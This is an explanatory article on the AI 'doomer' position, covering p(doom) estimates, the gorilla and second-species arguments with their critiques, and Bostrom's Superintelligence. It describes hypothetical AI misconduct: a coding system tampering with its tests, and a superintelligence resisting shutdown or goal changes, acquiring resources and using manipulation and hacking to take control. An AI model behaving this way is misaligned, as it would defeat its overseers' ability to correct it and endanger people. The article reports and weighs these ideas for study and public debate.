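# The "doomer" position on AI: its roots in Bostrom's Superintelligence and how the field has received it

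## What "doomers" are said to believe, and the terms needed

"Doomer" is an informal and mostly unfriendly word for someone who thinks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may well end humanity or take its future out of human hands. The argument is that an AI system more intelligent than humans could come to control what happens to them, much as humans now control what happens to gorillas. Such a system might treat people well, but those who hold this view think nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

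Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but discussion of it stayed largely among specialists until September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

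### The terms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This requires breadth, which AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* illustrates with chess. A program that beats every human player is still not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A system would be one if it outdid the best physicists at physics, the best generals at strategy, and most other experts in their own fields. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that matches or surpasses humans across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Many of the people worried about AI expect superintelligence to follow AGI.

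Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend. Suppose a company wants working software and rewards its coding system whenever the software passes a set of tests. If the system's goal becomes passing the tests, and it learns to tamper with them, it is misaligned. This doesn't require malice. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) makes the same point about the extinction scenarios, including one in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories.

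An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists extinction as one of four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, far below the technology it could have reached; reaches that technology in a dismal and irreparable form; or reaches it in good shape but later ruins its prospects. Bostrom illustrates the definition with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people see it the other way around. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years, and only the second war would deprive humanity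 of that future. A war whose survivors rebuild would be terrible, but it would not meet the definition of an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's definition uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species, which leaves it unclear how to count a world that AI systems inherit from us. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the possible definitions because it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One open choice is whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value. Most people who talk about AI and doom simply mean that humans die or lose control.

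Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose their say over their future. For example, AI systems could run the economy and the armies while people live in comfort but can't change anything by vote or revolt. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes this from death. Axios reported that he expects humans to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, but says only that most people *could* die if that happens.

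The last term, p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and despite the word "doom" it does not imply that the catastrophe is inevitable. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares someone with a p(doom) of 20% to a fan who gives a team one chance in five and would bet at 4 to 1 against it, even if the two sides have never met. The number is a degree of belief. It can't be based on past frequency, since humanity has not gone extinct before, and there is usually no formal model behind it either.

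A p(doom) figure is at least more precise than a label such as "optimist". When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she replied that she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%.

Two people who give the same number may be answering different questions. Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Some set a deadline. Some count only AI systems that slip out of control, while others also include people using AI to build weapons. The figures below come from the Axios article and *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely tied to the bleakest forecasts.

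| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | within 20 years | MIRI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | over 50% | "the existential threat" | none given | MIRI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
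| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", unspecified | none given | Axios |

Hinton's two figures may not contradict each other, since only the lower one has a deadline. Deadlines also change when people repeat the estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", about six years sooner.

Shendruk's main complaint is fair, though, that a percentage makes an estimate look like a measurement when there is no data behind it. Hinton agrees about the data, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". But the lack of data doesn't mean the risk is small. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. It would be reckless to treat the cave as empty even though you can't work out the odds.

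### Who gets the label

The word "doomer" covers people with quite different opinions. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three of them. The mildest is that extinction by AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it. A stronger opinion is that extinction is highly probable, and that trying to prevent it is worthwhile even though the attempt will probably fail. AISafety.info places Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with the bleakest forecasts, and others at MIRI in this group. The third opinion is that extinction is inevitable and there is no point in trying to prevent it. That is roughly what "doomer" means in arguments about climate change, but few people hold this opinion about AI. MIRI doesn't hold it, and argues in its statement that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe.

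The mildest view has had distinguished support since at least 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed, by Veiga's count. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

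The signatures make it hard to claim that only outsiders or people ignorant of the technology take the risk of extinction seriously, but they can't show that the argument is right. The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how AI would kill anyone, and a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it in good conscience.

Estimates of p(doom) have long varied widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, through 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland, to over 90% for Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed names for people in different ranges, though they never caught on: "fractionalist" for below 2%, "AGI-wary" for 2% to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20% to 80%, and "AGI-grim" for above 80%. Bensinger also wanted separate terms for people's views on what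 should be done, because two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about whether and when anyone should build AGI.

The label also implies beliefs that many so-called doomers reject. One is hostility to technology in general, but plenty of them are enthusiastic about progress and make an exception for AI. Another is that catastrophe is imminent. The case "isn't about imminence", Russell said in one of the 20 interviews behind Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Many would rather call themselves advocates of AI safety.

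Three plainer names avoid most of this confusion. The first is the near-certainty view, that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. This claim is conditional, so someone could hold it and still have a p(doom) of 30% if they think governments will probably step in before anyone builds superintelligence.

The moderate-risk view is that catastrophe is likely enough to demand action, but not overwhelmingly likely. People who hold this view typically put the chance between a few percent and about half. Someone who says 5% may agree more with a sceptic than with someone who says 50% about how AI systems will behave, but people across this range judge the risk too high to accept, as anyone would if an aircraft had the same odds of crashing.

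Sceptics think the chance of AI ending humanity is negligible, or too speculative to guide policy. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, comes close to saying both. He calls any estimate a wild guess and says doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told the Associated Press that the arguments are "sci-fi" and unsound.

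The simplest argument for acting on a risk of a few percent counts only people now alive. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. Bostrom also counts future people. A billion people at a time, for the billion years the Earth may stay habitable, comes to at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10^16 × 10^-8, or a hundred million lives. Many people distrust sums that multiply an enormous number by a tiny one, but the moderate-risk view can do without them because Gowers' sum doesn't depend on future generations.

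Some people are undecided. Gowers, for example, joined the panel because, in the post's words, "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it".

### Extinction and the harms already here

Worry about extinction differs from worry about AI systems that discriminate, take people's jobs or spread misinformation. Those harms are happening or close at hand, and they don't require a superintelligence. The label "AI ethics" is often used for the researchers and campaigners who focus on them. Many of them think that others exaggerate the speed of AI progress, and regard AGI as science fiction or a scam. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what to expect from the technology, as well as about what matters.

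A person can worry about both AI's existing harms and extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for action on misinformation and malicious use as well as extinction in its 2023 press release. Critics reply that in practice attention to one worry reduces attention to the other. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown, at a time of growing opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, responded by calling talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid harms already known.

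*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of that charge in three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news items about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group saw none. The items about existential threat made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, job losses or misinformation, which participants still rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threat rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That would support the critics, but it fell just short of statistical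 significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

The experiment is decent evidence of how a handful of headlines affects members of the public, but it can't settle Lennard's complaint, which is mostly about executives and what they would rather not discuss.

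## The gorilla analogy

A short argument for worrying about superintelligence compares humans with gorillas. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. This modest advantage in general intelligence was enough for humans to develop language, technology and complex societies, and it compounded as each generation built on the last. As a result, what happens to gorillas now depends more on people than on anything the gorillas do. Bostrom concludes that if machines come to surpass humans in general intelligence, our fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

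The passage leaves some steps out. Written in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas because humans have more general intelligence, which they have used to build language, technology and complex societies.
2. Any beings with a comparable advantage in general intelligence over others would gain comparable control over them.
3. A superintelligence would have at least that much of an advantage over humans.
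4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence, humanity's fate will depend more on what it does than on what humans do.

Bostrom never states the general rule in step 2, but the argument needs it, because the gorillas alone are just one case. The preface's wording also becomes stronger. In one sentence a superintelligence "could become very powerful", and in the next our fate "would depend" on it.

The conclusion is that humans would depend on a superintelligence, which does not mean they would go extinct. A patient under anaesthetic depends entirely on the surgeon, and usually wakes up. Extinction follows only with two more premises. The superintelligence must have goals incompatible with human survival, and people must be unable to change those goals or stop the system in time. Bostrom asserts the second premise in the preface, where he says that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent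 people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so we would probably get only one chance. He argues for the first later in the book, based on the claims that almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence (the orthogonality thesis) and that agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, such as resources (instrumental convergence).

The gorillas' history hints at how a bad outcome could come about without malice. Bostrom sometimes notes that they are now at the edge of annihilation, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Hardly anyone wants gorillas to die out, but people want the timber, farmland and minerals found where gorillas live.

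### Russell's and Ngo's versions

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) made the comparison part of a longer argument and named it the gorilla problem. The problem, as quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book, is whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. This definition covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

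Russell also points out that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago. Gorillas are a little like AI developers in that their line produced its own superiors. Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes Russell's conclusion that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

The more important addition is an account of what goes wrong. Russell attributes the worry to the way AI researchers have understood intelligence, rather than to a "vague fear of being superseded". They count a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. If people give it the wrong objectives, more intelligence makes the result worse. Russell's example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which companies typically design to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing users things they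 like, but also by changing the users, since people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. Russell blames this for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That is a strong claim, but the example only requires that a simple program pursue its objective in a way its makers didn't intend.

To address this problem, Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from people's choices. Such a machine would have a reason to let itself be switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood something. Russell therefore allows for a good outcome. If developers build safety into AI systems from the beginning, he told Noema in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, "maybe we could coexist indefinitely and even flourish".

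Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, restated the idea without the gorillas in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. Once AIs are better at the tasks by which people keep that control, and if they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the second species argument, and defends a version with four claims:

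1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo argues only that all this has a significant chance of happening without a concerted effort to prevent it. The conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* supports the claims about goals by arguing that many training environments reinforce the pursuit of goals, which will sometimes generalise to a larger scale. It adds that human desires are complex and that existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

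This is a better argument than the sentence about gorillas because its doubtful premises are explicit. You can accept that AIs will become much more intelligent than people and still deny that they will have large-scale goals of their own. Other versions leave the assumption about goals unstated. The summary in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, goes from humans losing control to the future losing most of its value, with no premise about what the AIs would want.

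### Mice, leopards and stone-age geniuses

Many people who take the risk seriously think the analogy is weak. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He notes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent.

Other pairs of animals also count against the general rule. The LessWrong forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that the usual comparison has a sample size of one. Lions and leopards quite often kill the chimpanzees they live alongside, although the chimpanzees are smarter. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that elephants have not in any sense beaten gnats. Katja Grace is also the main author of the AI Impacts page, so this objection comes from someone who has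 tried to state the argument fairly.

The LessWrong post suggests that intelligence does matter, because there is a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals, and a species on the smarter side of it beats every species on the other. There could be another such divide between humans and future AI, but the author thinks this is an open question and had seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that there is one.

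Ngo's wording suggests a reply. A chimpanzee is cleverer than a mouse, but neither can farm, make weapons or plan a campaign, so the chimpanzee's extra intelligence gives it no way to rule. A superintelligence would by definition be better than humans at these things. The physical limits on brains also suggest that the gap could be large. Carlsmith notes that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock runs about ten million times faster. He adds that a computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

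That reply deals with the examples of mice and leopards, but it makes the argument depend on the definition of superintelligence rather than on what happened to other animals. The question is then whether anyone can build a system that good at science, strategy and persuasion, which the gorilla analogy doesn't help answer.

Another objection is that human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation rather than from individual brains. Carlsmith remarks that a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated, and from banks, markets and messaging systems that let millions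 of people work together.

If that is right, an AI as smart as one person would gain very little from its intelligence alone, and a somewhat smarter one wouldn't gain much more. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years. The mathematician John von Neumann, famous for his exceptional intelligence, worked on the project, and it still took that long.

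The objection seems right as a correction to the popular version of the argument, but Bostrom's preface already contains most of it. In his account, humans' modest advantage in intelligence matters because it led to language and technology, whose benefits compounded. The objection weakens the argument only if AIs can't draw on accumulated knowledge as people do, but Grace's best guess is that they will "easily do better than humans" at extracting information from humanity's stockpile, and at coordinating. In support, commenters on the LessWrong post point out that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes, and that a person can read only a small fraction of the text used to train a language model.

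One commenter replied that AI still can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or it doesn't, and humans already do. That would leave only a difference in speed, though this may be enough for the analogy to hold. Another commenter imagined being awake only one day a month while everyone else carried on as normal, and expected to be completely overwhelmed by developments after a few such days.

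Grace also argues that people decide what an AI may do with its knowledge. Bob can use society's technology because he has money and legal rights. An AI without them might do brilliant work while its owner keeps all the proceeds. Even among humans, Grace argues, intelligence doesn't reliably overcome such disadvantages: people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

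Figures about people are weak evidence about a system that outperforms every person at nearly everything. The point about rights and money is stronger, but lacking them restrains AIs only while people refuse to give them money, accounts and authority, and a business that wants its AI to get more done has a reason to grant these. We also can't assume that someone would switch the AI off. In a 2015 remark that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees haven't flicked humanity's off switch. They had reasons to, but humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be better at that than we are.

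Butterick thinks the gap between intelligence and power is a reason to worry more. If an AI could dominate people by other means, its intelligence would be irrelevant. Butterick expects dangerous AI to be "brutally stupid", like an advertising network that manipulates people very effectively. That danger is possible, but it is different from the one the gorilla analogy describes, and the analogy doesn't support it.

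### Corporations

Grace's best-known challenge applies the argument for AI risk to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and they can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. Their goals, such as revenue, differ from human welfare, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals we would like. By the same reasoning, corporations should take control of the future from us. They do seek power and cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

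The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people. Carlsmith argued in 2021, the year before Grace's post, that human abilities limit what corporations can do, and human values guide them, in ways that wouldn't apply to a corporation with no humans in it. Employees can refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or resign. Grace anticipates this reply and answers that the argument should then mention these differences, so that it applies to AIs and not to companies. That is fair, and a defender can add that the AIs would have abilities no group of humans has and would not need human cooperation to use them. But this means that superhuman ability and imperfect goals alone are not enough to make something an existential threat.

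The post *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* questions the choice of corporations as the example, since the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation. We should expect the most powerful organisations to pose the largest risks, just as we should with AI systems. The comparison is less comforting with governments, because a state can fine a company or break it up, but no one has that authority over a great power. Governments have also fought world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to put civilisation at risk. Humanity has survived them so far, but that does not prove that powerful organisations are safe.

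### Who makes the first move

Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build intelligent machines and how much power they give them.

Bostrom agrees that this is an advantage. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that "we get to build the stuff", so in principle people could build a superintelligence that protects human values. Russell similarly compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of a superior alien civilisation, except that we have some say over AI. He doubts that we are using that influence. In *Human Compatible*, he imagines an email exchange in which aliens warn humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an out-of-office reply.

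People have some control over how AI is built, but Carlsmith calls whether that control will be adequate "a substantially further question". He also finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning sobering, since evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and humans still invented contraception.

*Superintelligence* opens with a story about wasting the first move, *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. A flock of sparrows, tired after days of nest-building, imagines how easy life would be with an owl to build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. Pastus, the elder, proposes that they look for an owl egg or an abandoned owlet. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding an egg. The flock flies off to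 look, except for two or three sparrows who stay behind to work on taming. They find it as hard as Pastus said, especially with no owl to practise on, and fear that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom doesn't reveal the ending, and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

The sparrow fable fits our situation better than the gorilla analogy does, because in the fable the weaker animals choose to bring the stronger one home. It also shows that "we" make the first move only in a loose sense, since the sparrows who worry about taming the owl don't decide when the egg arrives.

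The sparrow fable is too gloomy in one respect, because AI developers have some influence over their systems' goals, whereas the sparrows can't change an owl's appetite for small birds. Pastus also has a point about practice. Developers can study weaker AI systems before anyone builds a superintelligence, as if the sparrows had owlets to practice on. People who hold the near-certainty view doubt that methods that work on weaker systems will work on a superintelligence, while many who hold the moderate-risk view are more hopeful.

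In the first essay of *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), Carlsmith reduces the second species argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this an intuition pump and still often uses it when there is time for only two sentences, but regrets that it presents a new kind of mind mainly as a competitor.

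The analogy gives a good reason to be careful about building something more capable than ourselves, but little more. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can accept it as readily as someone who puts it at 95%. We can't infer from it what goals a machine will have, or whether its makers will be able to correct it. Grace, after pages of objections, still considers existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but doesn't see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely".

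## The argument of Bostrom's Superintelligence

Most of Bostrom's 2014 book is about the steps that the short gorilla passage in its preface skips, from how a machine could overtake humans to why it might then pursue something incompatible with our survival. Few of these steps were new. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, describes Bostrom's contribution as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from "the margins of academic thought".

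### The sources before 2014

Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, but the only work by him in the bibliography of *Superintelligence* is a paper from 1950. Bostrom takes from that paper the idea of a "child machine", a simple program that people would educate into an adult mind instead of writing that mind directly.

The central idea of Superintelligence came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was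 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Bostrom writes that most early AI researchers never considered machines smarter than people, let alone the dangers of building them. He lists some exceptions in an endnote. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. By 1970 I. J. Good was calling for an association to deal with the risks.

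Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that nearly every kind of advanced AI system would have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) adopted the idea but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good reason to do it.

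Yudkowsky had been writing about the problem since at least 2001, and *Superintelligence* cites nine of his works. One is a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom quotes its warning against assuming that other kinds of mind have human motives. Yudkowsky's example is the covers of old science fiction magazines, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, on the mistaken assumption that a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

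Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom also follows Yudkowsky in placing the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence that continues far beyond both. If that is right, AI might take a long time to reach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein's very soon afterwards.

Yudkowsky's work came before *Superintelligence* and influenced it, so the near-certainty view doesn't descend from Bostrom. The book brought the ideas to a much larger audience. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it.

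Some of the book's background is much more optimistic. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom joined an online discussion group run by the California-based Extropy Institute in 1996. Its members wanted people to build superintelligence, which they hoped would help eliminate disease and even death.

### The intelligence explosion

Bostrom turns Good's argument into a schematic equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power, which is the effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, which is how strongly the system resists improvement:

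dI/dt = O / R

At first, people supply nearly all of the effort. As the system gets better it does more of the work itself, and eventually it contributes more than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. For simplicity, suppose that from then on the system does all the work, so that O = I. Suppose also that its intelligence starts at 1 and that we measure time in years. How its intelligence then grows depends on recalcitrance.

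If recalcitrance stays constant at 1, then dI/dt = I. The solution, I = e^t, grows exponentially and doubles about every eight months.

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = I, the system gets better at research exactly as fast as the research gets harder. Then dI/dt = 1, and intelligence grows linearly, as I = 1 + t.

If recalcitrance falls as the inverse of intelligence (R = 1/I), every gain makes the system a better researcher and makes the next gain easier. Then dI/dt = I² and I = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at the end of the first year.

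| Years after the start | R constant | R rises with I | R falls as 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2 | no finite value |
| 3 | 20.1 | 4 | no finite value |

Bostrom works through the constant and falling cases but not the linear one. In his version of the falling case, people keep contributing a steady effort, which doubles the system's ability every 18 months before the crossover. At the crossover the system's own effort equals theirs, and the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity. No real machine would reach infinity, because the physical limits of computing would raise recalcitrance first. Bostrom offers the two cases only as illustrations.

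He also claims that a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance rises moderately. That is true, but only if recalcitrance is very low to begin with. When O = I, the percentage growth rate is 1/R, so any rise in recalcitrance slows it. If recalcitrance rises only as the square root of intelligence, for example, the system reaches 6.25 after three years instead of 20.1. But if the unit of time in the table were a day instead of a year, even linear growth would take the system to 366 times its starting level within a year.

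Bostrom gives some reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. One is a hardware overhang, meaning that by the time someone writes human-level software, there may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at high speed. Another is a content overhang. A system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he can't rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group post on this part of the book, defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries.

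One reader who commented on *Superintelligence 6* thought the case for a fast takeoff was weak. The reader argued that overhangs are one-off gains that developers had probably already used up, so the case has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power. The reader has turned out to be largely right about the content overhang. Developers now train language models on a large part of the internet from the start, so a system that reaches human level will already have learned from most of the available text. Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggested that AI research might hit a wall of growing complexity, which in Bostrom's terms would mean a steep rise in recalcitrance.

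The equation also needs a scale of intelligence, and Bostrom doesn't provide one. If one researcher finds that I is growing exponentially, another who measures its logarithm will find linear growth in the same machine. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* considers the book's thin account of what intelligence is to be the biggest problem with its argument. Recalcitrance is just as hard to measure, since it can only be inferred from how much progress a given effort produces. The equation is useful for organising disagreements about takeoff speed, but it can't produce a forecast unless you assume most of the answer.

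### Decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff speed matters mainly because it affects the gap between competitors. Suppose a second project follows the same path as the first, six months behind. In the linear case, the leader is at 4 when the follower is at 3.5, and the lead matters less and less. In the exponential case, the leader stays 1.65 times ahead. In the falling-recalcitrance case, the leader reaches 100 before the follower has doubled.

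Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to allow "complete world domination". If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, he thinks the first project will almost certainly finish before another one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects could develop together without any of them dominating. Even a project with a large lead could lose it if others copied its ideas, or if a government taxed it, seized it or broke it up. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage that Brundage quotes, doubts that one project could get so far ahead. Hanson thinks intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it".

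A machine with a large lead would still have to turn that lead into power. Bostrom lists six abilities that would help: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. The machine wouldn't need a body. He thinks a screen would be enough to start with, if it let the machine communicate with a human accomplice. The likely result is what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top.

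A machine that outdid every individual human might still be unable to overpower humanity, because human power rests largely on cooperation. Bostrom accounts for this by saying a machine has a "superpower" in research or business only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A fast takeoff could produce such a machine before anyone was ready. After a slow takeoff, a machine would face competitors that were almost as capable.

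### Almost any goal, and similar means

Bostrom uses the two theses from his 2012 paper to argue that a machine able to take over the world might also be motivated to do so.

The orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This skill is equally useful for silly and noble goals. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

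Many people find this hard to accept because they expect a sufficiently clever machine to realise that counting sand is pointless or that killing people is wrong. Bostrom's claim is compatible with there being moral truths that anyone who fully understands them will act on. A machine could lack whatever it takes to understand them and still be superb at planning. He borrows an example from Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. That preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to satisfy it.

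Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is otherwise hard to refute, largely because it is so modest.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The machine that calculates pi, for example, will produce fewer digits if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, and more if it becomes smarter, invents better technology or gets more computers. So it has a reason to preserve itself and its goal, improve its intelligence and technology, and acquire resources, even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy wealth.

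The thesis of convergent goals also has exceptions. Bostrom notes that a machine might accept being switched off if it expected its makers to build a successor with the same goal. It might change its own goals if others could inspect them and would only make deals with a partner they trusted. The most alarming convergent goal, unlimited acquisition of resources, applies most clearly to a machine without serious rivals. An AI with ordinary powers has a reason to want more computers, just as most people have a reason to want more money, but theft is usually a bad plan for both. The thesis is much more frightening when the machine already has a decisive strategic advantage.

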